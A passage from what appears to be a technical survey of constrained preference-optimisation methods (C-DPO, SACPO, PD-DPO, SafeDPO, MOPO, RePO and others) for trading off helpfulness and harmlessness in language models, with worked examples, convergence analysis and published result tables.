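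They suggest that GPT-4o-mini fails to separate the two qualities, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but raising the multiplier may instead mostly select answers that cost models score favorably, without making them noticeably safer to another reader. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

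The thresholds in these experiments are also a poor guide to acceptable harm. Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the two models started from different average costs. They trained their cost models only on comparisons, without the terms that gave zero a meaning in Safe RLHF. A threshold chosen this way still determines the weight automatically, but it sets a required improvement over a particular starting model rather than a level of safety that an outsider could check.

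LARA suits a developer who cannot retrain the model or whose requirements change often, since a new threshold needs only a new search. However, it takes more compute each time the model is used, because the model has to write 20 answers for each one the user sees.

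## Constraints built into direct preference optimisation

A developer who can retrain the model doesn't need to generate 20 answers for each one the user sees, because training can build the trade-off into the model. Safe RLHF does this with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward model, a cost model and fresh responses throughout. DPO can aim for the same policy using preference pairs. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ on harmlessness, the best policy is again the reference model multiplied by $e^{(r_0+\lambda r_1)/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $r_0$ is the helpfulness score and $r_1$ the harmlessness score. As in the derivation of DPO, comparing two responses removes the rescaling:

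$$\beta\,[h(y_1)-h(y_2)]=\big[r_0(x,y_1)-r_0(x,y_2)\big]+\lambda\,\big[r_1(x,y_1)-r_1(x,y_2)\big].$$

The left side is DPO's margin, so DPO would reach the constrained optimum if labellers chose between responses by the combined score. In the phone example with a harmlessness floor of 1, the multiplier is 0.77, and the combined score of A (full instructions) is 0.69 higher than that of C (refusal). Labellers who followed this score would pick A over C two thirds of the time. A model that fits their choices makes A twice as likely as C, as the constrained optimum does.

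Real labellers can't do this, because the score contains a multiplier that nobody knows in advance. They judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The methods differ mainly in how they combine these judgments and how they choose the multiplier.

### Relabelling the pairs

Liu, Zheng and Sun's Constrained DPO (C-DPO) computes the combined score from previously trained reward and cost models. Cost is high for harmful answers, so the combined score is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

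1. The two scoring models rate every response in the preference dataset once.
2. In each pair, the response with the higher combined score becomes the preferred one, and the language model trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.
3. The trained model writes four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the cost model scores them.
4. The multiplier rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. Training then returns to step 2.

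At the end, the developer keeps the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit.

Liu and colleagues prove that step 2 finds the best policy for the current multiplier if the dataset is large enough and its labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for the combined score. If Slater's condition also holds, the policy found with the right multiplier solves the constrained problem. But the labels in step 2 don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the response with the higher score is always labelled as preferred, however small the difference.

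In the phone example, any multiplier between 0.5 and 1 gives combined scores that rank A (full instructions) first, C (refusal) second and B (the cautious partial answer) last. The relabelled pairs are therefore the same throughout this range, and training on them for long enough produces a model that nearly always gives full instructions. Just above 1, C overtakes A and training leads to refusals instead. No multiplier produces the mixture the constraint requires. In a large dataset, different pairs switch at different multipliers, so the model changes more gradually, but the theorem no longer covers the result.

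The experiment used Llama-2-7B, 15,000 BeaverTails examples and a cost limit of 0. The multiplier started at 0.5 and settled at around 0.4.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, multiplier of 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, multiplier of 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

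C-DPO met the limit and kept more than half of the reward that DPO gained. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less clear. That model started from Alpaca-7B, and its cost is far below the limit, so it gave up reward for more safety than the limit required. A fairer comparison is with C-DPO at a multiplier of 1, which has 2.5 points more reward than Safe RLHF at a slightly higher cost. All these figures come from the scoring models used in training, so over-optimisation may have inflated C-DPO's results.

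*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) overstates C-DPO's safety by crediting it with "explicit safety guarantees". The costs at a multiplier of 0.4 have a standard deviation of 16.70, so if they are roughly symmetric, nearly half of the answers score as unsafe. In one published sample, the model trained with this multiplier explained how to smuggle goods across a border. With a multiplier of 1, the model responded to the same prompt with advice on licences and customs clearance.

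### Finding the multiplier first

C-DPO retrains the language model every time the multiplier changes. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by finding the multiplier from the reference model's scored responses before any training, as LARA does. In the phone example, the dual function's value is 2.07 at a multiplier of 0, 1.72 at 0.77 and 2.21 at 1.5, and a simple search finds the multiplier where it is lowest.

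MoCAN is for developers who have scoring models. In the experiments, the reference model generated 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the reward and safety models scored them, and gradient descent found the multiplier. MoCAN then relabels preference pairs by the combined score and trains the language model once with DPO. Unlike C-DPO, it draws the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so a response with a slightly higher score is sometimes labelled as the worse one. The labels therefore keep information about how strong each preference is.

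Huang and colleagues also define the constraint slightly differently, requiring the trained model to be safer than the reference model by at least a chosen margin. In the phone example, the reference model scores 1.33, so the floor of 1 becomes a margin of −0.33. This form suits scores learned from rankings alone but, like LARA's thresholds, it doesn't set an absolute level of safety.

A second version, PeCAN, needs no reward or safety model. The developer first trains one language model on helpfulness pairs and another on safety pairs, both with DPO. PeCAN then scores responses using beta times the log-ratio between each of these models and the reference model, as in the derivation of DPO. With one constraint, PeCAN trains three language models in total.

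The theory covers imperfect scoring models, provided that some policy exceeds every safety margin and that the true optimum meets the constraints according to the estimated scores. The loss in the objective is then at most proportional to the error in the reward model, and the shortfall in safety is at most proportional to the error in the safety model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, object that the condition on the true optimum is hard to verify. The theorem also measures errors on the reference model's responses, so a large error on a response that the reference model rarely gives adds little to the measured error, even though training could make that response common.

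Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN on Alpaca-7B with eight safety margins from −1.4 to 5.4. The trained models nearly met the constraints, and their safety improvements were close to those the dual function had predicted. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, MoCAN also had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety win rates among the methods compared, which included Safe RLHF and DPO on one dimension.

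They also found that C-DPO's multiplier update doesn't stop at zero. If a model trained for helpfulness alone already meets the limit, the multiplier can become negative, and training then rewards harm. With a harmlessness floor of 0.2 in the phone example, the multiplier would settle at about −0.10 and lower harmlessness from 0.24 to exactly 0.2. This probably did no damage in the C-DPO experiment, where the multiplier stayed positive, but a lower bound of zero would easily fix it.

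### Training on one dimension and then the other

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid combined scores by using the fact that $e^{a+b}=e^a e^b$. The closed form splits into two parts:

$$\pi_r\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\;e^{r_0/\beta},\qquad \pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\pi_r\;e^{\lambda r_1/\beta}.$$

The model $\pi_r$ is the best policy for helpfulness alone. The constrained optimum is the best policy for harmlessness when $\pi_r$ is the reference model and the KL penalty is $\beta/\lambda$. The SACPO method therefore runs DPO first on helpfulness pairs and then on safety pairs, using this reference model and penalty for the second run.

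In the phone example, training on helpfulness gives A, B and C probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Then training on harmlessness with a beta of 1/0.77, or 1.30, multiplies these by about 1, 2.2 and 10. After rescaling, they become 55.8%, 16.3% and 27.9%, which is exactly the constrained optimum. In theory the order of the two runs doesn't matter, although with real networks and limited data it might.

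Splitting the training lets the helpfulness and safety datasets use different prompts. One run can also use a different algorithm, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable.

SACPO's drawback is that its training procedure doesn't use the safety threshold. The developer has to supply the multiplier instead, and a wrong guess leads to a different level of safety. In the phone example, a multiplier of 0.39 instead of 0.77 gives only half the required harmlessness. Wachi and colleagues prove bounds on the loss of reward and the violation of the constraint, assuming Slater's condition. According to Du and colleagues, these bounds depend on the gap between the multiplier used and the correct one, and this gap can be arbitrarily large. SACPO is therefore closer to a weighted sum than to a method that enforces a threshold.

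Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B both more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. They also propose P-SACPO, which merges models to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Primal-dual DPO and its loss

Primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO), the method of Du and colleagues, promises to find the multiplier without a reward model. It also begins with ordinary DPO on helpfulness pairs. The derivation then follows MODPO's, except that the gap in reward between the two responses comes from the helpfulness model's log-ratio instead of a reward model. If $y_s$ is the safer response, $y_u$ the more harmful one and $h_r$ the log-ratio of the helpfulness model to the reference model, the loss is

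$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\big[\,h(y_s)-h(y_u)-h_r(y_s)+h_r(y_u)\,\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Subtracting $h_r$ from $h$ cancels the reference model and leaves the log-ratio of the model in training to the helpfulness model. The loss is therefore DPO on safety pairs, with the helpfulness model as the reference and a beta of $\beta/\lambda$, which is the same loss as in SACPO's second run.

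In theory, PD-DPO adds a way to update the multiplier. After each round, the model answers new prompts, and several people judge whether each answer is safe. If 30% call an answer unsafe, its estimated cost is the log-odds of 0.3, or −0.85. The average cost across answers determines whether the multiplier rises or falls, and the language model then trains again on the safety pairs.

Du and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the objective and the violation of the constraint both approach zero as the numbers of rounds, safety judgments and preference comparisons grow. The proof assumes that the data cover the relevant responses well, that Slater's condition holds, and that an upper limit on the multiplier is known. The guarantee applies to a model picked at random from all the rounds, so the last model could be worse.

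However, the guarantee is of little use for estimating a real model's error, because the bound grows with the number of possible combinations of prompt and response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. A version that collects new preference pairs during training removes the assumption about coverage, but its bound still depends on the number of possible combinations.

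The experiments also departed from the theory, because repeated human judgments are expensive. Most of the PD-DPO models used a fixed multiplier of 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another version started from the model with a multiplier of 2 and updated the multiplier using an existing cost model from the Safe RLHF project. The developer therefore either chooses the multiplier by hand, as in SACPO, or still needs a cost model.

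Du and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored its answers with the first-round reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. PD-DPO did best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, PD-DPO with fixed multipliers of 2 to 4 outperformed SACPO, SafeDPO and PeCAN, performed about as well as P-SACPO, and did worse than the third-round Safe RLHF model. Updating the multiplier added less than an hour of training and put PD-DPO clearly ahead of P-SACPO.

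Since the losses are the same, PD-DPO's lead over SACPO at a fixed multiplier must come from something else, such as the choice of multiplier, the starting point or the training settings. PD-DPO starts its safety training from the original fine-tuned model, whereas SACPO continues from the helpfulness model. Safe RLHF may have benefited from being scored by models from its own project, but this wouldn't fully explain its lead over PD-DPO, because PD-DPO also trained on that project's data. The memory savings are more certain, since the fixed-multiplier runs fitted on a single 96 GB GPU, which was too small for Safe RLHF.

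### Safety labels without a multiplier

SafeDPO drops the multiplier and trains only one model. According to *Suan* (2026), each response in its preference pairs also has a safe or unsafe label. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO reverses the preference. According to *BSO*, the loss also includes a safety margin for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, a heuristic that doesn't follow from the constrained problem.

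Suppose labellers mark full instructions (A) as unsafe and the other two phone answers, the partial answer (B) and the refusal (C), as safe. A then loses every comparison, however helpful it is, and its probability approaches zero with enough training. B still beats C 73% of the time, so at a beta of 1 the model ends up giving about 73% partial answers and 27% refusals. Harmlessness averages 1.54, but helpfulness drops from 1.33 in the reference model to 0.73, which counts as a collapse under the relative definition.

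That may be the right result for truly dangerous requests, and it prevents very safe answers from offsetting a few harmful ones in an average. But the developer can't set a particular level of harmlessness, and every unsafe label counts the same. The swap also leaves pairs of unsafe responses in their original order, so the model can still learn to prefer the more helpful of two harmful answers.

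The results so far suggest that this simplicity makes SafeDPO less effective. Du and colleagues found that SafeDPO performed significantly worse than PD-DPO, and LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO at a similar level of harmlessness. Both comparisons come from developers of rival methods.

Bi-factorial preference optimisation, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, also puts safety and helpfulness into one supervised loss. It uses a labelling function that ranks responses on both together. The balance depends on how the developer designs that function, and again the trained model does not have to meet any threshold.

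### Lower bounds on preferences

The thresholds discussed so far apply to scores, whose scale is often arbitrary. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead sets them on the probability that the model's answer beats a baseline answer. Its method, MOPO, maximises that probability on a primary dimension, minus a KL penalty, while requiring that probability to stay above a threshold on each secondary dimension.

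In the phone example, A has a 27% chance of beating a random answer from the reference model on harmlessness, B has 45% and C has 78%. A threshold of 50% requires the trained model to be at least as likely to win as to lose, which readers can understand without knowing how a reward model works. However, these chances saturate, as win rates do.

The closed form still applies, with these chances in place of scores. MOPO needs labels on every dimension for each pair but no reward model. It updates the multipliers and the language model together, and the language model learns by imitating responses in the dataset, with more weight on those that the closed form makes more likely.

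A finite dataset gives only an estimate of the chance of winning, so MOPO applies the threshold to a pessimistic version of that estimate. It reweights the data towards responses that make the model look worse on the secondary dimension, within a limit on how far the data weights may move. A looser limit gives a more cautious estimate. This is a sensible precaution that the other methods lack, but it doesn't guarantee that the threshold holds on new prompts.

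With suitable thresholds, solving the constrained problem gives a point on the Pareto front. Agnihotri and colleagues don't know suitable values in advance, so MOPO regularly resets each threshold to a fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. This weakens the constraint considerably. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model only just meets each new threshold, a threshold of 60% falls to about 35% after five resets. MOPO also replaces the reference model with a recent version of the trained model, so the KL penalty no longer limits the total drift. A developer with a fixed safety requirement would have to turn off the resets.

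The largest test had three objectives and started from Zephyr-7B. Reward models scored the answers, and the scores below are normalised.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| RLHF on harmlessness alone | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
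| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

PARM is a single model trained across all the preference dimensions. Agnihotri and colleagues say that MOPO has the most balanced trade-off, but its lowest score, 0.17, is the same as PARM's. MOPO scores higher than PARM on helpfulness and humour but lower on harmlessness. With two objectives and the much smaller phi-1.5 model, MOPO scored 0.29 on helpfulness and 0.26 on harmlessness, against 0.28 and 0.24 for PARM. These differences are smaller than the variation between the five runs.

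### When the network cannot match the closed form

The closed form assumes that the model can give every response any probability, which a real network can't do. The proof behind C-DPO, for example, treats each response's probability as a separate variable. Du and colleagues leave the case of a limited network to future work, because the constrained problem may no longer be convex.

The closed-form multiplier can be too low for the limited phone model, which makes two independent choices, each compliant with probability $p$. Suppose the reference model has $p=0.5$, so that A, B and C have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. With a beta of 1 and a harmlessness floor of 1, the closed form again gives a multiplier of 0.77. At that multiplier, the limited model's best policy has $p\approx0.65$ and a harmlessness of only 0.83. Reaching the floor takes a multiplier of about 0.88.

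Training with DPO introduces another error, because the result depends on which pairs are common in the data. Suppose the multiplier stays at 0.77 and the labels follow the combined score perfectly. The limited model's harmlessness ends at 0.50 if all the pairs compare A with B, at 1.00 if they all compare A with C, and at 1.66 if they all compare B with C. The cause is the same as in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where correct labels made a limited model worse.

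C-DPO can correct for both errors because it measures the trained model's cost before changing the multiplier. PD-DPO can also correct for them when it updates the multiplier. MoCAN and PeCAN save computation by calculating the multiplier from the reference model's responses, but they never check it against the trained model. SACPO has no feedback from the trained model either. Even with feedback, no multiplier gives the required policy for some limited models.

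In the MoCAN experiment, the predicted and measured safety improvements were close across the eight margins, which suggests that Alpaca-7B matched the closed form reasonably well. However, the experiment covers only one model and one safety score, and the same safety model made the predictions and measured the results. The predictions also rely on 128 samples per prompt, which is too few when beta is small. The closed form can then give high probability to a response that the reference model produces once in a million tries, and the samples will almost certainly miss it.

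A developer can keep most of the savings by measuring the trained model's safety on new prompts and adjusting the multiplier if the model misses the threshold. Du and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues extended the one-shot approach to several rounds in 2025 and analysed the gap that a limited network causes.

The table compares the methods for one safety constraint. The model counts include reward and cost models, which a developer may already have.

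| Method | Needed beforehand | Models trained | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Reward and cost models, cost limit | Three, with the language model retrained for each multiplier | The constrained optimum, with ample data and Bradley-Terry labels |
| MoCAN | Reward and safety models, safety margin | Three, each once | Errors proportional to those of the scoring models, if the true optimum is feasible under the estimates |
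| PeCAN | Pairs for each dimension, safety margin | Three language models | As for MoCAN, if the first two models fit their preferences exactly |
| SACPO | Data for each dimension, multiplier | Two language models | Bounds that depend on the error in the multiplier |
| PD-DPO, theoretical version | Pairs for each dimension, repeated safety judgments, upper limit on the multiplier | Two language models, one of them retrained each round | Errors that approach zero, for a model picked at random from the rounds |
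| PD-DPO, fixed multiplier | Pairs for each dimension, multiplier | Two language models | No guarantee of meeting a threshold |
| SafeDPO | Helpfulness pairs with safety marks, size of the extra margin | One language model | No guarantee for the trained model, according to Du and colleagues |
| MOPO | Pairs labelled on every dimension, fractions for resetting thresholds | One language model | A point on the Pareto front, if the thresholds are suitable |

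## Where multipliers fail: oscillation, impossible thresholds and averages

In the phone example, adjusting the multiplier step by step worked smoothly at a beta of 1, but it fails at a beta of 0.1. The floor on average harmlessness is again 1, the step size is again 0.5, and the correct multiplier is 0.98. Starting from zero, the multiplier soon cycles through 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. At the two lower values the best policy nearly always gives full instructions, and at the highest it nearly always refuses. Harmlessness averages 1 over the cycle, as required, but no single model in the cycle is close to the required mixture.

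This happens because a small beta makes the best policy very sensitive to the multiplier. In their paper on LARA, Chittepu and colleagues derive that as the multiplier rises, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by beta. Near the correct multiplier, harmlessness changes by about 1.7 per unit of the multiplier at a beta of 1 and by about 20 at a beta of 0.1. At the smaller beta, a step size of 0.5 overshoots badly, and the multiplier settles only if the step size is below about 0.1.

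### Circling around the solution

Primal-dual training doesn't find the best policy for each multiplier. It takes small steps on both sides, which can cause oscillation of another kind. The simplest example has one number for the model, $x$, and one for the multiplier, $y$:

$$\min_y\;\max_x\; xy.$$

The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither side can gain by moving alone. If both sides take a gradient step of size $\alpha$ at the same time, the updates are $x\leftarrow x+\alpha y$ and $y\leftarrow y-\alpha x$. The squared distance from the solution becomes

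$$(x+\alpha y)^2+(y-\alpha x)^2=(1+\alpha^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

so every step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. The point spirals outwards, however small the step size. Starting at $x=1$, $y=0$, the results are as follows.

| Step size | Steps | Distance of the last point | Distance of the average point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 145 | 1.44 |
| 0.032 | 1,000 | 1.67 | 0.03 |

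The average does better because positions on opposite sides of the solution partly cancel. Each step changes $y$ by $-\alpha x$, so after $T$ steps the average of $x$ is $(y_0-y_T)/(\alpha T)$, which is small as long as $y$ has not moved far. To keep $y$ from moving far, the step size must shrink as the planned number of steps grows. In the middle row the step size is too large, and even the average ends up further from the solution than the starting point.

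For primal-dual methods, theory usually guarantees that the average policy converges, which is of limited use to a developer who deploys the last model. To obtain the average policy, the developer would have to keep every checkpoint and answer each request with one chosen at random. Averaging the checkpoints' parameters, as in model soups, would only approximate that policy. In the phone cycle, the random choice would meet the floor on average, but two of the three checkpoints would have a harmlessness of almost 0.

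The $xy$ problem is less stable than real training in two ways. If the two sides take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new value of $x$, the point circles at a roughly constant distance from the origin instead of spiralling outwards. The KL penalty also damps the motion. Subtracting $\tfrac{\beta}{2}x^2$ from the objective makes even simultaneous updates spiral inwards if the step size is smaller than beta (for betas below 2). But developers often use betas of 0.1 or less, so this requires small steps.

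### Predicted updates

Li, Ju and Shroff propose an optimistic primal-dual method that is meant to make the last model converge. In each round, it predicts the next policy and the next multiplier from the previous round's predictions. It then makes the actual updates from the round's starting point, using the predicted multiplier to update the policy and the predicted policy to update the multiplier.

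A closely related rule for the $xy$ problem replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. At a step size of 0.1, the last point is 0.61 from the solution after 100 steps and 0.006 after 1,000. With ordinary simultaneous steps, the distances are 1.64 and 145.

The theorem for policies that can take any distribution over responses makes three assumptions: Slater's condition holds, the rewards are bounded, and the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. With suitable step sizes, the actual policy $\hat\pi_t$ and multipliers $\hat\lambda_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfy

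$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)+\|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t\|^2\;\le\; K\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\lambda^*$ are the solution and $K$ is a constant. The error in the last round, not just in the average, therefore shrinks geometrically.

For a real network, the last model reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the error in each update and on the minimum probability of a response. There are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so that minimum cannot exceed $10^{-470}$, and the bound is probably of little use for judging how close a particular model would get. Slater's condition also does not guarantee that a limited model has such a solution, as the duality gap for the phone model with two independent choices shows.

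Li, Ju and Shroff first tested the method on a problem with one prompt and two responses. The first response earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing, but the model may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives the first response 30% of the time, so it is the best policy. With a beta of 0.05 and a step size of 0.6, ordinary updates kept oscillating while optimistic updates converged. Near the solution, ordinary simultaneous updates also converge if the step size is below about 0.24.

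They then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Their implementation was simpler than the theory. The policy used standard PPO, and only the multiplier's update included the correction. Correcting only the multiplier may be enough. In the $xy$ problem, if the updates alternate and only $y$ uses the corrected gradient, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per round at a step size of 0.1.

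The optimistic method met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the ordinary method ended with worse safety. The optimistic method also scored higher on both reward and safety on test prompts, according to the same two scoring models. However, Li, Ju and Shroff deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The language model's learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, about ten times what others have used for similar training. The experiment shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps, which could reduce the need for tuning, but it doesn't show that the method beats a well-tuned ordinary one.

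### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

A multiplier that never moves cannot oscillate. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, therefore charge a fixed penalty, but only while the model misses the threshold. For a floor $b$ on average harmlessness, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\Lambda\,\max\{0,\;b-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1]\}.$$

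Unlike a weighted sum, this method stops applying the penalty once the model reaches the floor. In the phone example with a beta of 1 and a floor of 1, any penalty $\Lambda$ of 0.77 or more gives exactly the constrained optimum, so 5 gives the same policy as 0.77. In a weighted sum, a weight of 5 on harmlessness would make the model refuse more than 99.9% of the time.

The fixed penalty can also solve problems that no multiplier can. For the model that makes two independent choices, with a harmlessness floor of 1.25 and no drift penalty, training can settle only at the even balance $p=0.5$ if $\Lambda$ is above 2. Below $p=0.5$, the model gains helpfulness by complying more often, and above it, the penalty outweighs that gain.

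The main drawback is that the developer again has to choose a number, this time the size of the penalty. Pandit and colleagues prove that if the penalty is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, the best policy for the penalised problem has at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$. If rewards can be negative, the penalty has to be twice as large, because two policies can then differ by $2R_{\max}$. With rewards between −10 and 10 and an allowed excess of 0.01, the stated bound is 1,000 and the corrected one is 2,000. In practice they use a moderate penalty and do not calculate $R_{\max}$. They report that this keeps safety high, but without $R_{\max}$ the theorem gives no figure for how far the model might exceed the limit.

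A large penalty also makes training unstable near the threshold. The penalty applies in full if a batch averages 0.99 on harmlessness and vanishes if it averages 1.01, so noise can switch the update between two very different directions. The model then oscillates instead of the multiplier, and smaller steps are again the obvious remedy.

Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, so this result doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

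### Thresholds that no model can meet

Suppose a developer requires the phone model to average at least 2 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, with no other objective except staying near the reference model. The two scores of any mixture add up to at most 3, so every mixture misses at least one threshold. If both multipliers start at zero, they rise together, and the model approaches an even split between full instructions and refusals. Each score is then 1.5, 0.5 below its threshold. With a step size of 0.1, each multiplier keeps rising by 0.05 per step and reaches about 50 after 1,000 steps.

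By then the thresholds' multipliers take up nearly all of the total weight, leaving the KL penalty with only about 1%. A third objective with no threshold would have about as little. The model almost never gives the cautious partial answer, which the reference model gave a third of the time. The scores stop changing early on, so a developer who watches only them might not notice that the multipliers are still rising.

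The multiplier also keeps rising when the harmlessness threshold is exactly 3, which the model can meet only by always refusing. The rise gets slower and slower because the shortfall shrinks as the multiplier grows.

The simplest protection is to cap the multiplier. LARA searches for its multiplier only between zero and a chosen maximum, because otherwise the search might have no finite answer. If the threshold is unreachable, the search ends at the cap, so a multiplier that stays there is a sign that the threshold is impossible or the cap is too low.

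A cap that is too low weakens the constraint. In the phone example with a floor of 1, a cap of 0.5 excludes the correct multiplier of 0.77, so harmlessness settles at 0.62. A capped multiplier and a fixed penalty define the same problem, because the worst multiplier between 0 and $\Lambda$ is $\Lambda$ when the model misses the threshold and 0 when it exceeds it. They differ only in the method used to find the solution during training.

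Another approach is to relax the thresholds and charge for the relaxation. Each threshold $b_j$ becomes $b_j-s_j$, where $s_j\ge0$ is the slack, and the objective loses $\tfrac{c_j}{2}s_j^2$. At the solution, each slack equals the multiplier divided by $c_j$, so the update becomes

$$\lambda_j\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\;\lambda_j+\eta\Big(b_j-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_j]-\frac{\lambda_j}{c_j}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The last term reduces the multiplier in proportion to the multiplier's size, which stops it from growing forever and damps oscillation. With a charge of 10 on both thresholds, the multipliers in the impossible example settle at about 5 and both scores at about 1.5. Raising the charge on harmlessness to 40 lowers the helpfulness score to about 1.2 and raises the harmlessness score to about 1.8. The developer can use the charges to decide in advance which requirement to relax more.

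A penalty leaves a small shortfall even when the threshold is reachable. With a single harmlessness floor of 1 and a penalty of 10, harmlessness settles at about 0.93. For a firm safety requirement, it may be better to keep the threshold, cap the multiplier, and stop to reconsider if the multiplier reaches the cap.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A model can meet its threshold exactly, with a stable multiplier, and still give mostly harmful answers. The phone model that averages 1 on harmlessness gives full instructions, which score 0, about 56% of the time. Refusals, which score 3 and make up 28% of the answers, raise the average.

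A limit on average cost can let very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe. Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty also depends on the average cost, so it doesn't prevent this. They chose the average because, they argue, a limit on every response would make the optimisation brittle.

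Peng and colleagues take the stricter course and require every response to have a cost of zero or less. Their method, RePO, replaces the cost $C$ with the rectified cost $\max\{C,0\}$, so a very safe answer no longer earns credit that can pay for an unsafe one. Slater's condition always fails for this version, since an average of non-negative numbers can't be below zero. RePO therefore uses a penalty that only rises:

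1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model divides the answers into safe and unsafe.
2. PPO trains on helpfulness alone for the safe answers, and on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, divided by $1+\lambda$, for the unsafe ones.
3. The penalty $\lambda$ increases in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost, up to a cap.

In the phone example, if the cost is 1 minus the harmlessness score, only full instructions are unsafe. With beta fixed at 1, the model approaches the same mixture as with SafeDPO as the penalty grows: 73% partial answers and 27% refusals. This happens because refusals get no credit for being safer than required. Helpfulness at that mixture is 0.73, compared with 1.84 under the average constraint.

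The cap on the multiplier limits how strict RePO is. For Alpaca-7B the cap was 15, which would reduce full instructions in the phone example to about two in a million answers. But the penalty is proportional to the cost, so an answer only slightly over the threshold gets only a small penalty. If full instructions had a cost of 0.1, the penalty at the cap would be 1.5, and the model would give them 55% of the time.

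Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two models. The first three columns of results come from the reward and cost models used in training. The last column contains GPT-4o's safety judgments, mostly on different prompts.

| Starting model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
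| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost far below zero, yet more than 9% of its answers are unsafe according to the cost model. A more direct test used prompts on which nearly half of Alpaca-7B's answers were unsafe, even though their average cost was already below zero. Over five runs, training with an average constraint did not make the model safer, because the average cost already met the constraint. RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe answers.

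The comparison with Safe RLHF is not purely a test of rectification, though Peng and colleagues treat it as one. In the Llama runs, RePO's learning rate for the language model was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and RePO scaled the rewards down by a factor of 20. Rectification still probably accounts for much of the difference, because the Alpaca runs show the failure that the theory predicts.

### A safety test before release

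Another weakness of averages is that training only estimates them, so a model may meet the threshold on one sample of answers and miss it on the next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical test at the end of training.

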